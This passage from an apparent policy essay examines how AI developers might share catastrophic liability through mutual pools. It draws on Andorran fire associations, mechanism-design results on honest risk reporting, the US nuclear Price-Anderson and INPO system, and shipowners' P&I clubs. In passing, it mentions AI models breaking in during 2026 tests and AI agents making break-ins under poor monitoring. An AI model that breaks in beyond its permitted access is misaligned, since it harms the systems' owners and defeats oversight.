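Linking cover to contributions nearly doubled contributions, but people who suffered losses still recovered less than half of what they lost. Average contributions started in the low twenties under both rules, then fell much further under equal cover. The link was also less unfair to people who tended to contribute a lot. They earned about 10 tokens a round less than the others under equal cover, but only about 2.5 less with the link.

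Lévy-Garboua and colleagues think the high contributors were more averse to risk. That is plausible, but a simple test of risk aversion at the start of the sessions showed no clear connection with contributions. La Crema has an advantage over both versions because its members commit in advance and its collectors come for the money after a fire. The more important difference for AI is that everyone in the laboratory had the same chance of a loss and knew it. The experiment supports tying cover to contributions, but it can't show what happens when members hide their risk.

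### A loss's size and its probability

The size of a loss is easier to see after it happens. The commissioners in Canillo can confirm that a barn burned, and a court would decide how much a developer owed its victims. Sharing rules can also discourage members from making false claims about realised losses. *Pareto-Optimal Peer-to-Peer Risk Sharing with Robust Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) uses a standard rule under which each member's share never falls as the total loss rises. A member that hid part of its loss would then have to bear that part alone.

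An accident reveals much less about how likely it was. Suppose a developer's annual risk of an accident is equally likely to be 1 percent or 3 percent. After one accident, the chance that its risk is 3 percent rises from 50 to 75 percent. If it instead goes 50 years without an accident, that chance is still 26 percent. A pool could wait decades and still not know whether a member's report was true.

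La Crema's members don't report their probability of loss, and they can exploit this. Suppose the original four developers, with risks of 1 and 3 percent, adopted its rule. All face the same $20 billion loss, so honest announcements would lead to equal sharing, with the safer developers subsidising the riskier ones as before. But a riskier developer could announce $30 billion. The other three would then pay it $20 billion after an accident, enough to cover its whole loss. It would pay $6.7 billion instead of $5 billion after someone else's accident, but would still gain an average of $67 million a year. A safer developer would gain an average of $86 million a year by announcing only $10 billion.

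The pool could cap compensation at actual damages. This would stop the riskier developers from exaggerating, but the safer ones could still announce less and leave most of their own losses uncovered. This is adverse selection again, except that the safer members reduce their cover instead of leaving the pool.

Cabrales and colleagues assume that every farm is equally likely to burn and are unsure how well La Crema would work if the probabilities differed widely. They suggest sorting properties into classes of similar risk and running a separate pool for each. According to a 1904 account they quote, members of Andorran fire associations could refuse to insure a building with an above-average risk. Both solutions require members to recognise a risky building. Farmers can probably do that, but AI developers can't see most of what makes a rival dangerous.

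### Asking for the probabilities

The pool could ask members how likely they are to have an accident, and design the payments so that they tell the truth. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) gives conditions under which a syndicate can divide catastrophic losses optimally through its members' own choices, even if they disagree about how likely the losses are. But every member must know how the others evaluate the risks, so the result does not apply when developers have private information about their own risk.

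For members who do have private information, one approach is to charge each for the effect of its report on the others. The first such rules used the actual effect, which makes honest reporting each member's best choice whatever the others report. But the payments generally don't add up to zero, so these rules lack budget balance. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet solved this in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979) by using the expected effect instead.

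In their mechanism, each member reports its private information and the group takes the decision that is best for everyone according to the reports. Let gᵢ be the benefit that the other members can expect, on average, from the decisions that i's report will lead to. With four members, member i receives

gᵢ − (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ − gᵢ)/3.

One member receives each g in equal parts from the other three, so the payments add up to zero. Member i can change only gᵢ in the formula. Because i receives the expected benefit to the others as well as its own, it wants whatever is best for the whole group, and it gets that by reporting honestly if the others do too.

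Suppose four developers are deciding whether to fund a shared emergency team for $800 million a year, or $200 million each. Each developer bears its own accident losses. The team is worth $100 million a year to a safer developer and $300 million to a riskier one, so after paying its share, a safer developer would lose $100 million a year and a riskier one would gain $100 million. Each developer is equally likely to be either kind, independently of the others. The group should fund the team if at least three are riskier.

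A riskier developer that reports honestly has a 50 percent chance of getting the team. It could guarantee getting the team by claiming to value it at more than $500 million a year. This would raise the developer's expected benefit by $50 million, but its g would fall from $75 million to zero because the group would then fund the team even when the others didn't want it, so the developer would be $25 million worse off than if it had reported honestly.

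Together, the four developers gain an average of $75 million a year from this arrangement. But a safer developer loses an average of $31 million, counting the payments, so it would refuse to take part. The mechanism gives up the participation constraint to get honesty and budget balance. In this example, a larger payment from riskier to safer developers would solve the problem without tempting anyone to lie.

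### Why the pool can't have everything

No such adjustment would work for the insurance itself. Suppose again that each developer is equally likely to be safer or riskier, independently of the others, and that the pool gives every member full cover at its expected cost. A developer gets the same cover whatever it reports, so it will choose the report with the lower expected payment. Honest reporting is possible only if both reports lead to the same expected payment. To balance its budget, the pool must then charge everyone the same $400 million a year that drives safer developers away. It can get honest reports, balance its budget and keep membership voluntary only if it stops giving everyone full cover, as it would with a menu of contracts.

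Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, trace this general conflict to Myerson and Satterthwaite, who showed that there may be no efficient mechanism with all three properties when members' private information is independent. A larger group helps in La Crema, but it doesn't necessarily help elsewhere. They cite a result in which the probability that a group provides a shared good under any feasible mechanism falls towards zero as the group grows.

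The expected-externality mechanism also doesn't fit insurance well. It assumes that members value money linearly, so that losing $20 billion is 20 times as bad as losing $1 billion, but members join a pool because the larger loss would be more than 20 times as bad for them. It also assumes that each member's payoff depends only on its own private information, but in a pool that splits losses, one developer's hidden risk directly affects what the others can expect to pay.

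A pool can also keep members by limiting what they might owe. *Conformal Risk Sharing* (2026) points out that members leave when their worst possible obligation looks too high. Its method caps each member's obligation at a level that should hold with high confidence. The paper describes applying the method to insurance with a separate loss figure for each place and year, but a pool of AI developers has almost no loss history from which to calculate a cap.

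### Betting on other members' reports

The argument against full cover assumed that a developer could learn nothing about the others' risks from its own. Crémer and McLean (1988) drop that assumption in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*. They show that when bidders know things about each other that the seller doesn't, the seller can often earn as much as if it knew everything the bidders know, by attaching carefully chosen lotteries to the bids.

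The original four-developer example makes this unusually easy, because everyone knows that exactly two developers are riskier. If one riskier developer claims to be safer, the pool receives three reports of "safer" and one of "riskier". Assuming only one developer lied, it must be among the three. The pool can fine each of the three more than the $400 million a year that a developer would gain by lying, and give the money to the fourth. No developer then gains by lying when everyone else is honest, so contributions can be fair, payments can balance and everyone will want to join. But the pool would also receive two reports of each kind if all four developers lied, and no real pool would know exactly how many of its members were risky.

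Suppose instead that the pool knows only that risks tend to go together. A riskier developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a particular rival is also riskier, while a safer developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance. The pool lets developer A call itself safer only if it accepts a bet on B's report: A pays X if B reports being riskier and receives Y if B reports being safer. Setting Y at two-thirds of X makes the bet worth nothing on average to a truly safer developer, since 0.4X = 0.6Y. A riskier developer that took the bet would expect to lose

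0.6X − 0.4Y = X/3.

X must be $1.2 billion and Y $0.8 billion to cancel the $400 million gain from lying. The Bayesian Truth Serum, a method of scoring survey answers, relies on a similar link between what people know and what they expect others to say.

Smaller correlations require much larger bets. If the first chance is q and the second is 1 − q, deterring a gain of G requires

X = Gq/(2q − 1).

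X is $10.2 billion when the chances are 51 and 49 percent, but $100 billion when they are 50.1 and 49.9 percent, which is more than any of the four developers owns. A judgment-proof developer could accept such a bet, collect if it won and fail to pay if it lost, so the threat would not deter it.

Risk aversion causes trouble sooner. Liars dislike the bet too, so X can be somewhat smaller, but honest developers must still gamble every year on something unrelated to their own accidents. With a risk tolerance of $20 billion, a bet just large enough to deter lying would be as bad for an honest safer developer as a fixed cost of about $22 million a year when the chances are 60 and 40 percent, and about $270 million a year when they are 51 and 49 percent. The original pool with fair contributions saves that developer only $88 million, so in the second case it would do better to stay outside. *Extraction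 of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Robert with the general result that Crémer and McLean's conclusion fails if bidders are risk averse or limited in what they can pay.

Someone also has to take the other side of the bets. In Crémer and McLean's scheme the seller does, and may sometimes have to pay the bidders, so there is no budget balance. In a pool with at least three members, A can instead settle its bet on B's report with C, whose own report doesn't affect the result. Kosenok and Severinov prove that with three or more members, honesty, budget balance and voluntary membership are almost always compatible if members' information is correlated and no member has too many possible types. They require Crémer and McLean's condition and also that, whenever the pattern of reports looks wrong, the pool can pick out at least one report that no lone liar could have made, such as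 the fourth developer's report in the example above. Their proof still assumes that members value each extra dollar equally, so the size of the bets remains a problem.

These schemes also need members with different risks to have different beliefs about their rivals. If a safer and a riskier developer both thought that rival B had a 50 percent chance of being riskier, any bet on B's report would be worth the same to both and couldn't separate them. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) show in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that if the designer gives any weight to a model in which beliefs don't reveal a member's type, the scheme can't extract the full surplus. They conclude that full extraction is possible in only a negligible share of situations, whereas Crémer and McLean had found it possible in almost all of them.

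Kosenok and Severinov accept that their approach needs each participant's beliefs about the others to reveal its own type, but think this is reasonable in some industries. For instance, a company that surveys the ground before bidding for mineral rights learns about its rivals' prospects as well as its own. A developer that finds a flaw in a training method everyone uses may be in a similar position, and the break-ins by four companies' models during tests in 2026 suggest that some of the developers' risks are related. But a developer that knows its own security is careless learns little about anyone else's. Bets on rivals' reports could therefore help to reveal dangers that developers share, but not those peculiar to one company.

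## US nuclear operators and their shared insurance

American nuclear operators learn about each other's dangers by inspecting each other's plants, which is more direct than betting on reports. They also share losses in two ways. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, they pay the same amount for each large reactor towards an accident that harms the public. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, covers damage to the operators' own plants and charges less to operators that inspectors rate highly.

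### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Act caps what operators can owe the public for one accident. In return, operators must accept all liability up to the cap. They must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, enforces these rules. All American property and liability policies outside this system exclude nuclear accidents, much as some insurers are starting to exclude AI.

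According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the first layer of compensation is ordinary liability insurance. Each plant site must carry as much as the market offers, currently $500 million. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance and reinsurance companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium at about $1.5 million per site.

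The second layer is a pool of the operators. If damage exceeds $500 million, operators pay an equal share of the excess for each reactor of at least 100 megawatts, as a retrospective premium. Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits this to $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24.714 million due in any one year. With 95 reactors in the pool, the operators could pay about $15.0 billion in total. A surcharge of up to 5 percent could raise the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion.

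Above that amount the operators owe nothing. Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Anyone designing a similar government backstop for AI would also have to decide how to fund it.

Suppose one reactor causes $5 billion of damage. American Nuclear Insurers pays the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 reactors, including the one that had the accident, split the other $4.5 billion, which comes to $47.4 million per reactor. Because of the annual limit, they pay $24.7 million per reactor in the first year and $22.7 million in the second. Once payments pass 15 percent of the available money, a federal court has to approve a plan for which victims to pay first.

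| | $400 million accident | $5 billion accident | $20 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Insurers | $400 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| All operators together | nothing | $4.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Share of each reactor | nothing | $47.4 million | $165.9 million |
| Left for Congress to decide | nothing | nothing | $3.7 billion |

*Who pays for nuclear accidents of three sizes, including the surcharge where it applies.*

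A $20 billion loss would cost each member of the four-developer pool $5 billion. The same loss would cost nuclear operators $166 million per reactor, and they would have more than six years to pay. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar American accident, the limit would rise to $47.8 billion because it applies to each reactor separately. Operators could then owe nearly $500 million for every reactor in the pool, and about half the damage would still be left to Congress.

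A promise to pay after an accident is worth little if the operator can't afford to keep it, so each operator must show the NRC every year that it could pay, for instance with a letter of credit, government securities in escrow or enough cash flow. If an operator still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a claim on its property. An operator that could repay the NRC but doesn't may lose its licence.

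### The same charge for every reactor

The second layer closely resembles the efficient rule in Borch's theory of risk sharing, because what a reactor pays depends on the total damage and not on whose accident caused it. But there are no side payments to make the contributions fair. A plant with three times the average risk owes the same as any other. Size also has little effect on what is owed, since six 120-megawatt reactors at one site would together owe only as much as one large reactor.

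Operators of the safest plants might leave a voluntary pool, but they can't leave this one because membership is a condition of the licence. They have also had little reason to complain so far, since no accident's losses have reached the second layer.

Equal charges give an operator very little financial reason to prevent its own accidents. If the owner of a single reactor reduced its yearly chance of a $5 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent an average of $5 million a year in damage but save only about $47,000 a year in payments to the pool. An owner of 20 reactors would save about $950,000, because it pays 20 of the 95 shares. The cap weakens the incentive further, since nobody in the industry pays for damage above it. Critics call this a subsidy for nuclear power, while supporters reply that victims are compensated more reliably and perhaps faster than they would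 be through ordinary lawsuits.

Operators still have a strong reason to avoid a meltdown, because it would ruin an expensive reactor and end its income. The pool also gives them some reason to worry about each other's plants, and that incentive may have mattered more than the pool's effect on how they ran their own.

### Inspectors from other plants

In 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. Two months later, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects all their plants.

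Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that the Three Mile Island accident made operators realise that the Price-Anderson Act had turned them into each other's insurers, and that they created INPO in response. This is probably only part of the explanation. The insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over the accident, well within the $140 million of private cover then available, so the second layer paid nothing. The operators also had reason to fear that another accident would turn the public and the government against all of them. INPO says operators still support it because any one operator's actions can hurt them all.

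The fullest account of INPO's methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which in 2011 considered INPO as a model for oil companies. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third worked for other utilities and joined only for that inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two reviewing its findings. It examined equipment, maintenance, training and management, and watched the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies.

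INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of plants received a 1, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or 4. At a yearly conference, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain the grade right there. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

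Members pay for this through dues based on how many sites and reactors they have, which provide most of INPO's budget of about $110 million a year. Sharing the cost deals with the monitoring problem in the four-developer pool, where no member alone would pay for a proper check.

INPO also has to persuade operators to be frank, so it keeps its reports confidential, removes the plant's name from the lessons it shares and expects members not to use what they learn to gain a competitive advantage. But if INPO finds a breach of federal rules that the operator hasn't reported, it makes sure the NRC hears about it.

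### How a grade affects a premium

NEIL insures operators against their own losses, such as physical damage to a plant, the cost of decontaminating it and interruptions to its power production. It doesn't cover their liability to the public. An inspection affects what an operator pays NEIL, and whether it can keep its cover, in several steps:

1. INPO inspects the plant and grades it.
2. INPO shares the results with NEIL. In 2011, NEIL's staff could visit INPO's office to read the grades but couldn't take copies. INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains that members have since authorised it to give NEIL copies of its evaluation reports.
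3. NEIL charges lower premiums to plants with the best grades.
4. NEIL requires its members to take part in INPO, or else show how they will arrange equally good oversight. No operator had tried to leave INPO by 2011, and NEIL's board would have quickly discussed withdrawing the cover of one that did.
5. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, to pay for making a damaged reactor safe and cleaning up. Only NEIL sells this, so an operator without NEIL's cover would struggle to meet the conditions of its licence.

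The oil spill commission concluded that operators have a "tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's recommendations, but it didn't say how large the discount for a good grade was. The discount may matter less than the threat of losing coverage. Liability premiums are too small to influence a large company much, because even a surcharge that doubled the average premium would cost an operator only $1.5 million a year per site.

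After heavy losses, NEIL can also call on each member for an extra payment of up to ten times its annual premium. It requires members to keep an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral so that they can pay. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reports that NEIL had never needed to make such a call.

American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect each site and can add a surcharge to the liability premium based on what they find. According to Trout, the insurer's ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with an INPO safety index that is usually private. This is fairly good evidence that inspections reveal something real about a plant's safety, since several groups looking at the same plants reach similar conclusions, though they could all be missing the same problems.

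Inspections therefore affect the price of property insurance and of the first $500 million of liability cover, but not a reactor's share of the $15 billion above that. This seriously limits how well the nuclear example applies to AI, because the $15 billion layer is the part that most resembles a pool for developers' catastrophic losses.

NEIL's property insurance helps protect the public because accidents that threaten the public usually damage the plant too. An AI system could help criminals attack hospitals without damaging any of its developer's computers, so a property insurer would have no reason to prevent the attack. A mutual for AI developers modelled on NEIL would instead have to cover the harm its members do to others.

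### What happens to a badly run plant

INPO gradually increases the pressure on a weak plant. It first works with the plant's managers and may arrange help from other operators. If this fails, INPO's chief executive takes the problem to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would put its property insurance at risk.

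INPO's best-known intervention was at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the owner's response, INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. In response to these concerns, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The owner then submitted a restart plan, which an industry panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

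This shows that INPO was willing to force out a member's management, which is more than most industry bodies would do. But doing so took more than three years from the first warnings, and INPO's inspections and letters alone didn't solve the problem. A pool of AI developers would need to act much faster if a member was about to release a dangerous model.

### One accident in 400 reactor-years or one in 20,000

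Nuclear insurers had to price a rare catastrophe with almost no past accidents to learn from, as an insurer of AI developers would. The Rasmussen Report, a 1975 study for the US government, estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A 1981 study that Trout describes inferred from insurers' premiums that they assumed about one in 400. With 95 reactors, the government's figure would mean an accident about every 210 years, and the insurers' figure one about every four. In 1992, an NRC study of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

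Insurers, who had their own money at stake, came closer than the government's experts did, which is encouraging for anyone hoping that insurers could price AI risk. But the comparison somewhat favors the insurers. The Rasmussen Report came out before Three Mile Island and the 1981 study after it, so the insurers may have already seen the kind of accident they were pricing.

A premium is also an imperfect guide to how likely an insurer thinks an accident is, because it has to cover expenses and smaller claims as well as the worst accident, and because insurers tend to charge extra when they are uncertain. In 2025, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. At that price, American Nuclear Insurers would take about 455 years to collect the $500 million it might have to pay, which seems to imply nearly the same accident rate as in 1981. A rate of one per 400 reactor-years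 would have meant about ten meltdowns since Three Mile Island, but American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since then without one.

The plants may have become much safer, or insurers may always have charged more than they thought the risk warranted. Both are probably partly true. The nuclear record is better evidence that insurers can avoid charging too little for a rare disaster than that they can estimate its probability.

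It also gives little reason to expect that commercial cover for AI will grow large enough to replace a pool. Nuclear insurers have become confident enough to pass less of their risk to reinsurers. But the most cover that American Nuclear Insurers will sell has not grown much since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Most of the money now available for a large accident comes from the operators' promises to each other.

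### Who made the plants safer

By 2011, the industry had cut what the oil spill commission called its collective radiation accident rates to a sixth of their 1980s level, and automatic emergency shutdowns had also fallen significantly. At the end of 2024, INPO reported that workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents were near their lowest levels ever. But emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO says its members are struggling to halve the number of serious events from the 2021 level.

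It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to insurance. INPO and the federal requirement for property insurance both date from the aftermath of Three Mile Island, and every American operator belongs to INPO, so there are no plants outside it to compare. The NRC also introduced a new oversight system in 2000 to correct weaknesses in the old one, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits the NRC, INPO and regulation that focuses on the most serious risks. Operators also had a commercial reason to improve, because a plant that shuts down less often sells more electricity.

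The direct effect of insurance prices was probably small, because liability premiums are low and every reactor owes the same share of the second layer. Insurance seems to have mattered more by making it almost impossible to leave INPO. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear regulation with bank regulation, credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk.

INPO's success doesn't show that the industry could have managed without the regulator. The NRC ordered the shutdown at Peach Bottom, even though Devanney considers INPO's inspectors far more competent than the NRC's and they may well know more about running a plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted both bodies for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. A pool of AI developers that paid its own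 inspectors would face the same question.

### What AI developers lack

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that lawmakers should apply the nuclear model to AI. Developers would be liable for catastrophes up to a cap, whether or not they had been careless, and would have to buy insurance. One of his reasons is that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A compulsory premium would make them pay for a risk they might otherwise ignore. Insurers would probably have to pool their resources to offer enough cover, so they wouldn't be competing with each other. Trout therefore expects them to monitor developers, fund safety research and press for stricter rules.

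He attributes the nuclear industry's success at regulating itself partly to peer pressure, a shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action. Policymakers could encourage all of these in AI. But AI developers lack some other advantages that nuclear operators had.

The most important difference is that nuclear operators have a regulator that can close them down, whereas no American agency licenses frontier AI models. To hold an NRC licence, operators must join the second layer, prove that they can pay, and buy the property insurance that ties them to INPO. Without an equivalent, an AI developer that disliked its inspection results could leave the pool. A law requiring insurance, as Trout proposes, would do part of what licensing does, but somebody would still need the power to stop an uninsured developer.

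Nuclear technology also changes slowly. The industry uses a few known designs at fixed sites, so an inspector can learn what a well-run plant looks like and expect most of it to be the same two years later. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would increase 64-fold in the two years between inspections. INPO monitors plants between its main inspections, but AI inspectors would need to examine each important new model before its release, often without an established standard to judge it by.

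Finally, AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas most American utilities traditionally had their own territories and so had little to lose by showing one another how to run a plant safely. This difference has shrunk. INPO acknowledges that utilities now compete in some places but says they still share safety information. Wolak and Taylor, however, warn that changes in the electricity industry have created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances.

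The oil spill commission faced a similar problem when it asked whether oil companies could copy INPO. Their technology varied more than nuclear plants' did, and the head of the federal offshore drilling agency warned that they might not want inspectors to see confidential designs. Companies also wanted assurance that cooperating on safety wouldn't expose them to antitrust claims. The commission still recommended an industry safety institute, with changes to protect proprietary information. AI developers would need at least as much protection, since an INPO-style team at OpenAI would include engineers from Google and Anthropic. They could use independent evaluators instead, but would lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that made INPO effective.

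## Shipowners' liability clubs and a plan to copy them for AI

Shipowners insure each other too, but their mutuals, called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, rely more on claims records than on inspections. British owners founded the first one in 1855, a year after a new law exposed them to claims for injuries and damage that ordinary marine insurers didn't want to cover. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) recounts this history in proposing similar pools for AI. Twelve of the clubs form the International Group, which covers more than 85 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to PortNews' *Chinese P&I insurer bids to become International Group's 13th club* (2026).

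### Paying before and after a loss

A club charges its members what it expects their claims, reinsurance and administration to cost, and adds nothing for profit. Each owner agrees on a rate per ton for each ship and pays most or all of it early, as an advance call. West P&I, for example, collects its call for 2026/27 in four equal instalments.

If claims run high, the club asks its members for more premium. Steamship Mutual lets its directors levy additional premiums until they close the policy year, which clubs usually do about three years after it starts. Owners generally pay these retrospective premiums. In the early 2000s, *A Practitioner's Approach to Marine Liability Pricing Using Generalised Linear Models*, by Gedalla, Jackson and Sanders, put members' bad debts at less than 5 percent of total premium.

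An owner could try to avoid a further call by leaving, so clubs charge departing members a *release call*. West has set its release call for 2026/27 at 15 percent. An owner with a yearly call of $1 million would pay $150,000 to settle that year, or could provide a bank guarantee instead. Under the International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023), an owner who has paid a release call can still face calls for the very largest claims. AI developers would need a similar rule, since an incident can stay hidden for months and a member could otherwise leave before the pool had to pay for it.

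### One claim through the layers

Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) sets out who pays for a large claim in the policy year that began in February 2026. The owner's club pays the first $10 million and the pool of clubs pays the next $90 million. Reinsurance that the clubs buy jointly covers the next $2.25 billion, although Hydra, an insurer the clubs own, pays up to about $100 million a year of this.

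Anything above $2.35 billion is *overspill*, which the clubs have promised to share among all their members. They have also bought reinsurance for the first $1 billion of overspill, so owners would face an overspill call only for a claim above $3.35 billion.

For this call, each ship owes at most 2.5 percent of the maximum liability that a 1976 convention sets for a ship of its size. A ship with a convention limit of $40 million would owe at most $1 million. Marsh's *The Pooling Agreement* (2025) put the theoretical ceiling for one claim at $8.9 billion, or $1 billion for oil pollution.

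| | The *Dali*, $2.8 billion (2024/25 layers) | A $5 billion claim (2026/27 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's club | $10 million | $10 million |
| Pool of clubs | $90 million | $90 million |
| Joint reinsurance, including Hydra | $2 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Overspill reinsurance | $700 million | $1 billion |
| Call on all members | nothing | $1.65 billion |

In March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit a bridge in Baltimore, killing six construction workers. *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the resulting claim is the clubs' largest ever and the first to reach the overspill layer. One reinsurer initially refused to pay $180 million of it. The clubs had combined free reserves of $6.8 billion, so they could advance the money until the reinsurer agreed to pay. A new AI pool without reserves would have had to ask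 its members for the money immediately.

A $20 billion loss, like the one in the four-developer example, would exceed the clubs' ceiling by about $11 billion. Until 1998 the ceiling was about $18 billion, and the clubs required each other to offer that much cover, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 April 1999* (1999). The Commission objected that this requirement kept clubs from competing for owners who wanted less cover, and the clubs cut it to $4.25 billion.

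Commercial reinsurers can also withdraw when they fear many losses at once. In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, reinsurers pulled out of some war cover in the Persian Gulf, and several clubs gave 72 hours' notice of cancellation. The clubs' pooled mutual cover stayed in force, according to *Gulf War Risk Insurance Pulled as Reinsurers Exit* (Schuler, 2026). Reinsurers also limit their cover for malicious cyberattacks. They pay at most $1.6 billion a year in total for the parts of claims above $750 million, according to Skuld's summary for 2026/27. Reinsurers would probably be similarly reluctant to cover an AI pool, because one flaw or wave of attacks could affect several developers.

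### How a bad record raises a club's share

The clubs divide the part of a claim between $10 million and $50 million using a formula based on each club's tonnage, premiums and claims record. For the part between $50 million and $100 million, the club that brings the claim covers 7.5 percent, and all the clubs share the rest by tonnage, as the American Club explains.

In 1999, the three factors in the formula had equal weight. If a club had fractions t of the Group's tonnage, p of its premiums and c of its past claims, its share of a pooled claim was

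(t + p + c)/3,

before an adjustment for how much it had previously received from the pool compared with what it had paid in. Willis Towers Watson's *Protection & Indemnity 2016* (2016) reports that a change in 2013 gave the loss record more influence and made it take effect sooner.

Suppose a club has a 10 percent share of every measure in the formula, the clubs together bring $300 million of claims to the pool each year, and the formula counts the past twenty years. (The pool's losses in 2025/26 were slightly above $300 million.) The club then has one extra claim that costs the pool $30 million. It pays $3 million of this immediately. Its share of past claims rises from 10 to about 10.45 percent, which raises its share of later pooled claims by 0.15 percentage points. It therefore pays about $450,000 more a year for twenty years, or $9 million on top of the initial $3 million.

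The club therefore pays $12 million of the $30 million, in addition to the first $10 million, which it always pays. If the formula ignored the club's record, that share would be only $3 million. The larger share gives the club a reason to watch its members, and the formula still spreads the cost over many years.

The method works less well for disasters. Under the current layers, a club with a tenth of the Group would initially pay about $22 million, excluding Hydra's share, for a claim as large as the *Dali*'s. That is less than 1 percent of the total. The club would pay the same for a $100 million claim, because joint reinsurance covers everything above that amount.

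It would work even less well for four AI developers. If they used the 1999 formula and one of them had the only accident on record, that developer would owe half of the next loss instead of a quarter. But about 92 percent of years have no accident, so the developer would have a one-in-five chance of going twenty years without paying anything extra.

### What small claims reveal about large ones

Clubs also use each owner's loss record to set the price of its cover. At first every member paid the same rate per ton, according to the UK P&I Club's *Fair and sustainable pricing*, but clubs now set a separate rate for each member. Gedalla and colleagues found that underwriters relied mainly on a fleet's past claims, although they also judged the quality of its management.

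Small claims are common enough that a club can use them to tell careful owners from careless ones. Between 1985 and 1995, 99 percent of claims stayed within a single club's retention, then $5 million, and only one or two a year reached the joint reinsurance. Suppose a careful fleet averages one small claim a year and a careless one averages three, and a club initially thinks a new fleet is equally likely to be either. If the fleet has 15 small claims in five years, the probability that it is careless rises to 99.8 percent. Catastrophes are so rare that a club could watch an owner for decades without learning which kind it was, as with the developers' 1 and 3 percent risks.

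Small claims could still help to predict catastrophes if both had the same causes, but clubs historically thought large claims were mostly random and had little to do with how well an owner ran its ships. They therefore gave the loss record little weight in the pool. When they price individual fleets, many also count only part of a large claim, so that one piece of bad luck doesn't distort the record. One such rule, in figures from the broker Lockton for 2025, counts the first $2.5 million in full and a tenth of the rest up to $10 million. Any claim of $10 million or more, including the *Dali*'s, would therefore count as $3.25 million.

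The *Dali* is mixed evidence on whether large claims are random. Federal investigators traced its first blackout to one loose wire, which might happen to a careful owner. But prosecutors allege that the operator knowingly ran the ship with unsafe modifications, including a fuel pump that wouldn't restart automatically after a blackout, according to gCaptain's *Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case*. If the prosecutors are right, the ship was dangerous long before the crash, but a claims record might not have shown it.

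For the rarest losses, the clubs learn about types of ship instead of individual owners, and they adjust each type's rate for the joint reinsurance to its history of very large claims. Container ships pay $1.02 per ton in 2026/27, 15 percent more than a year earlier, while the rate for tankers carrying heavier oils fell to $0.58. A 100,000-ton container ship pays about $13,000 a year more than before, even if its wiring is sound. This crude pricing is possible because there are so many ships of each type, whereas an AI pool would have only a few developers to compare.

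A developer's minor incidents might be some evidence of its catastrophic risk. For example, poor monitoring could allow both small break-ins by AI agents and a much worse one. But copyright claims are little evidence of whether thieves could steal a model, and a developer with weak security may have no losses until someone exploits that weakness. A pool that priced members on all their claims could easily charge a safer developer more than a riskier one.

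### Keeping records attached to owners

An owner with a bad record would like to move to a club that doesn't know about it. The 2023 agreement therefore requires the new club to obtain the owner's record from the old one. If the owner refuses to release it, the new club must not insure the ship. A club that breaks this rule loses most of the pool's protection for that ship for two years. During that time, the joint reinsurance covers only the part of a claim above $150 million.

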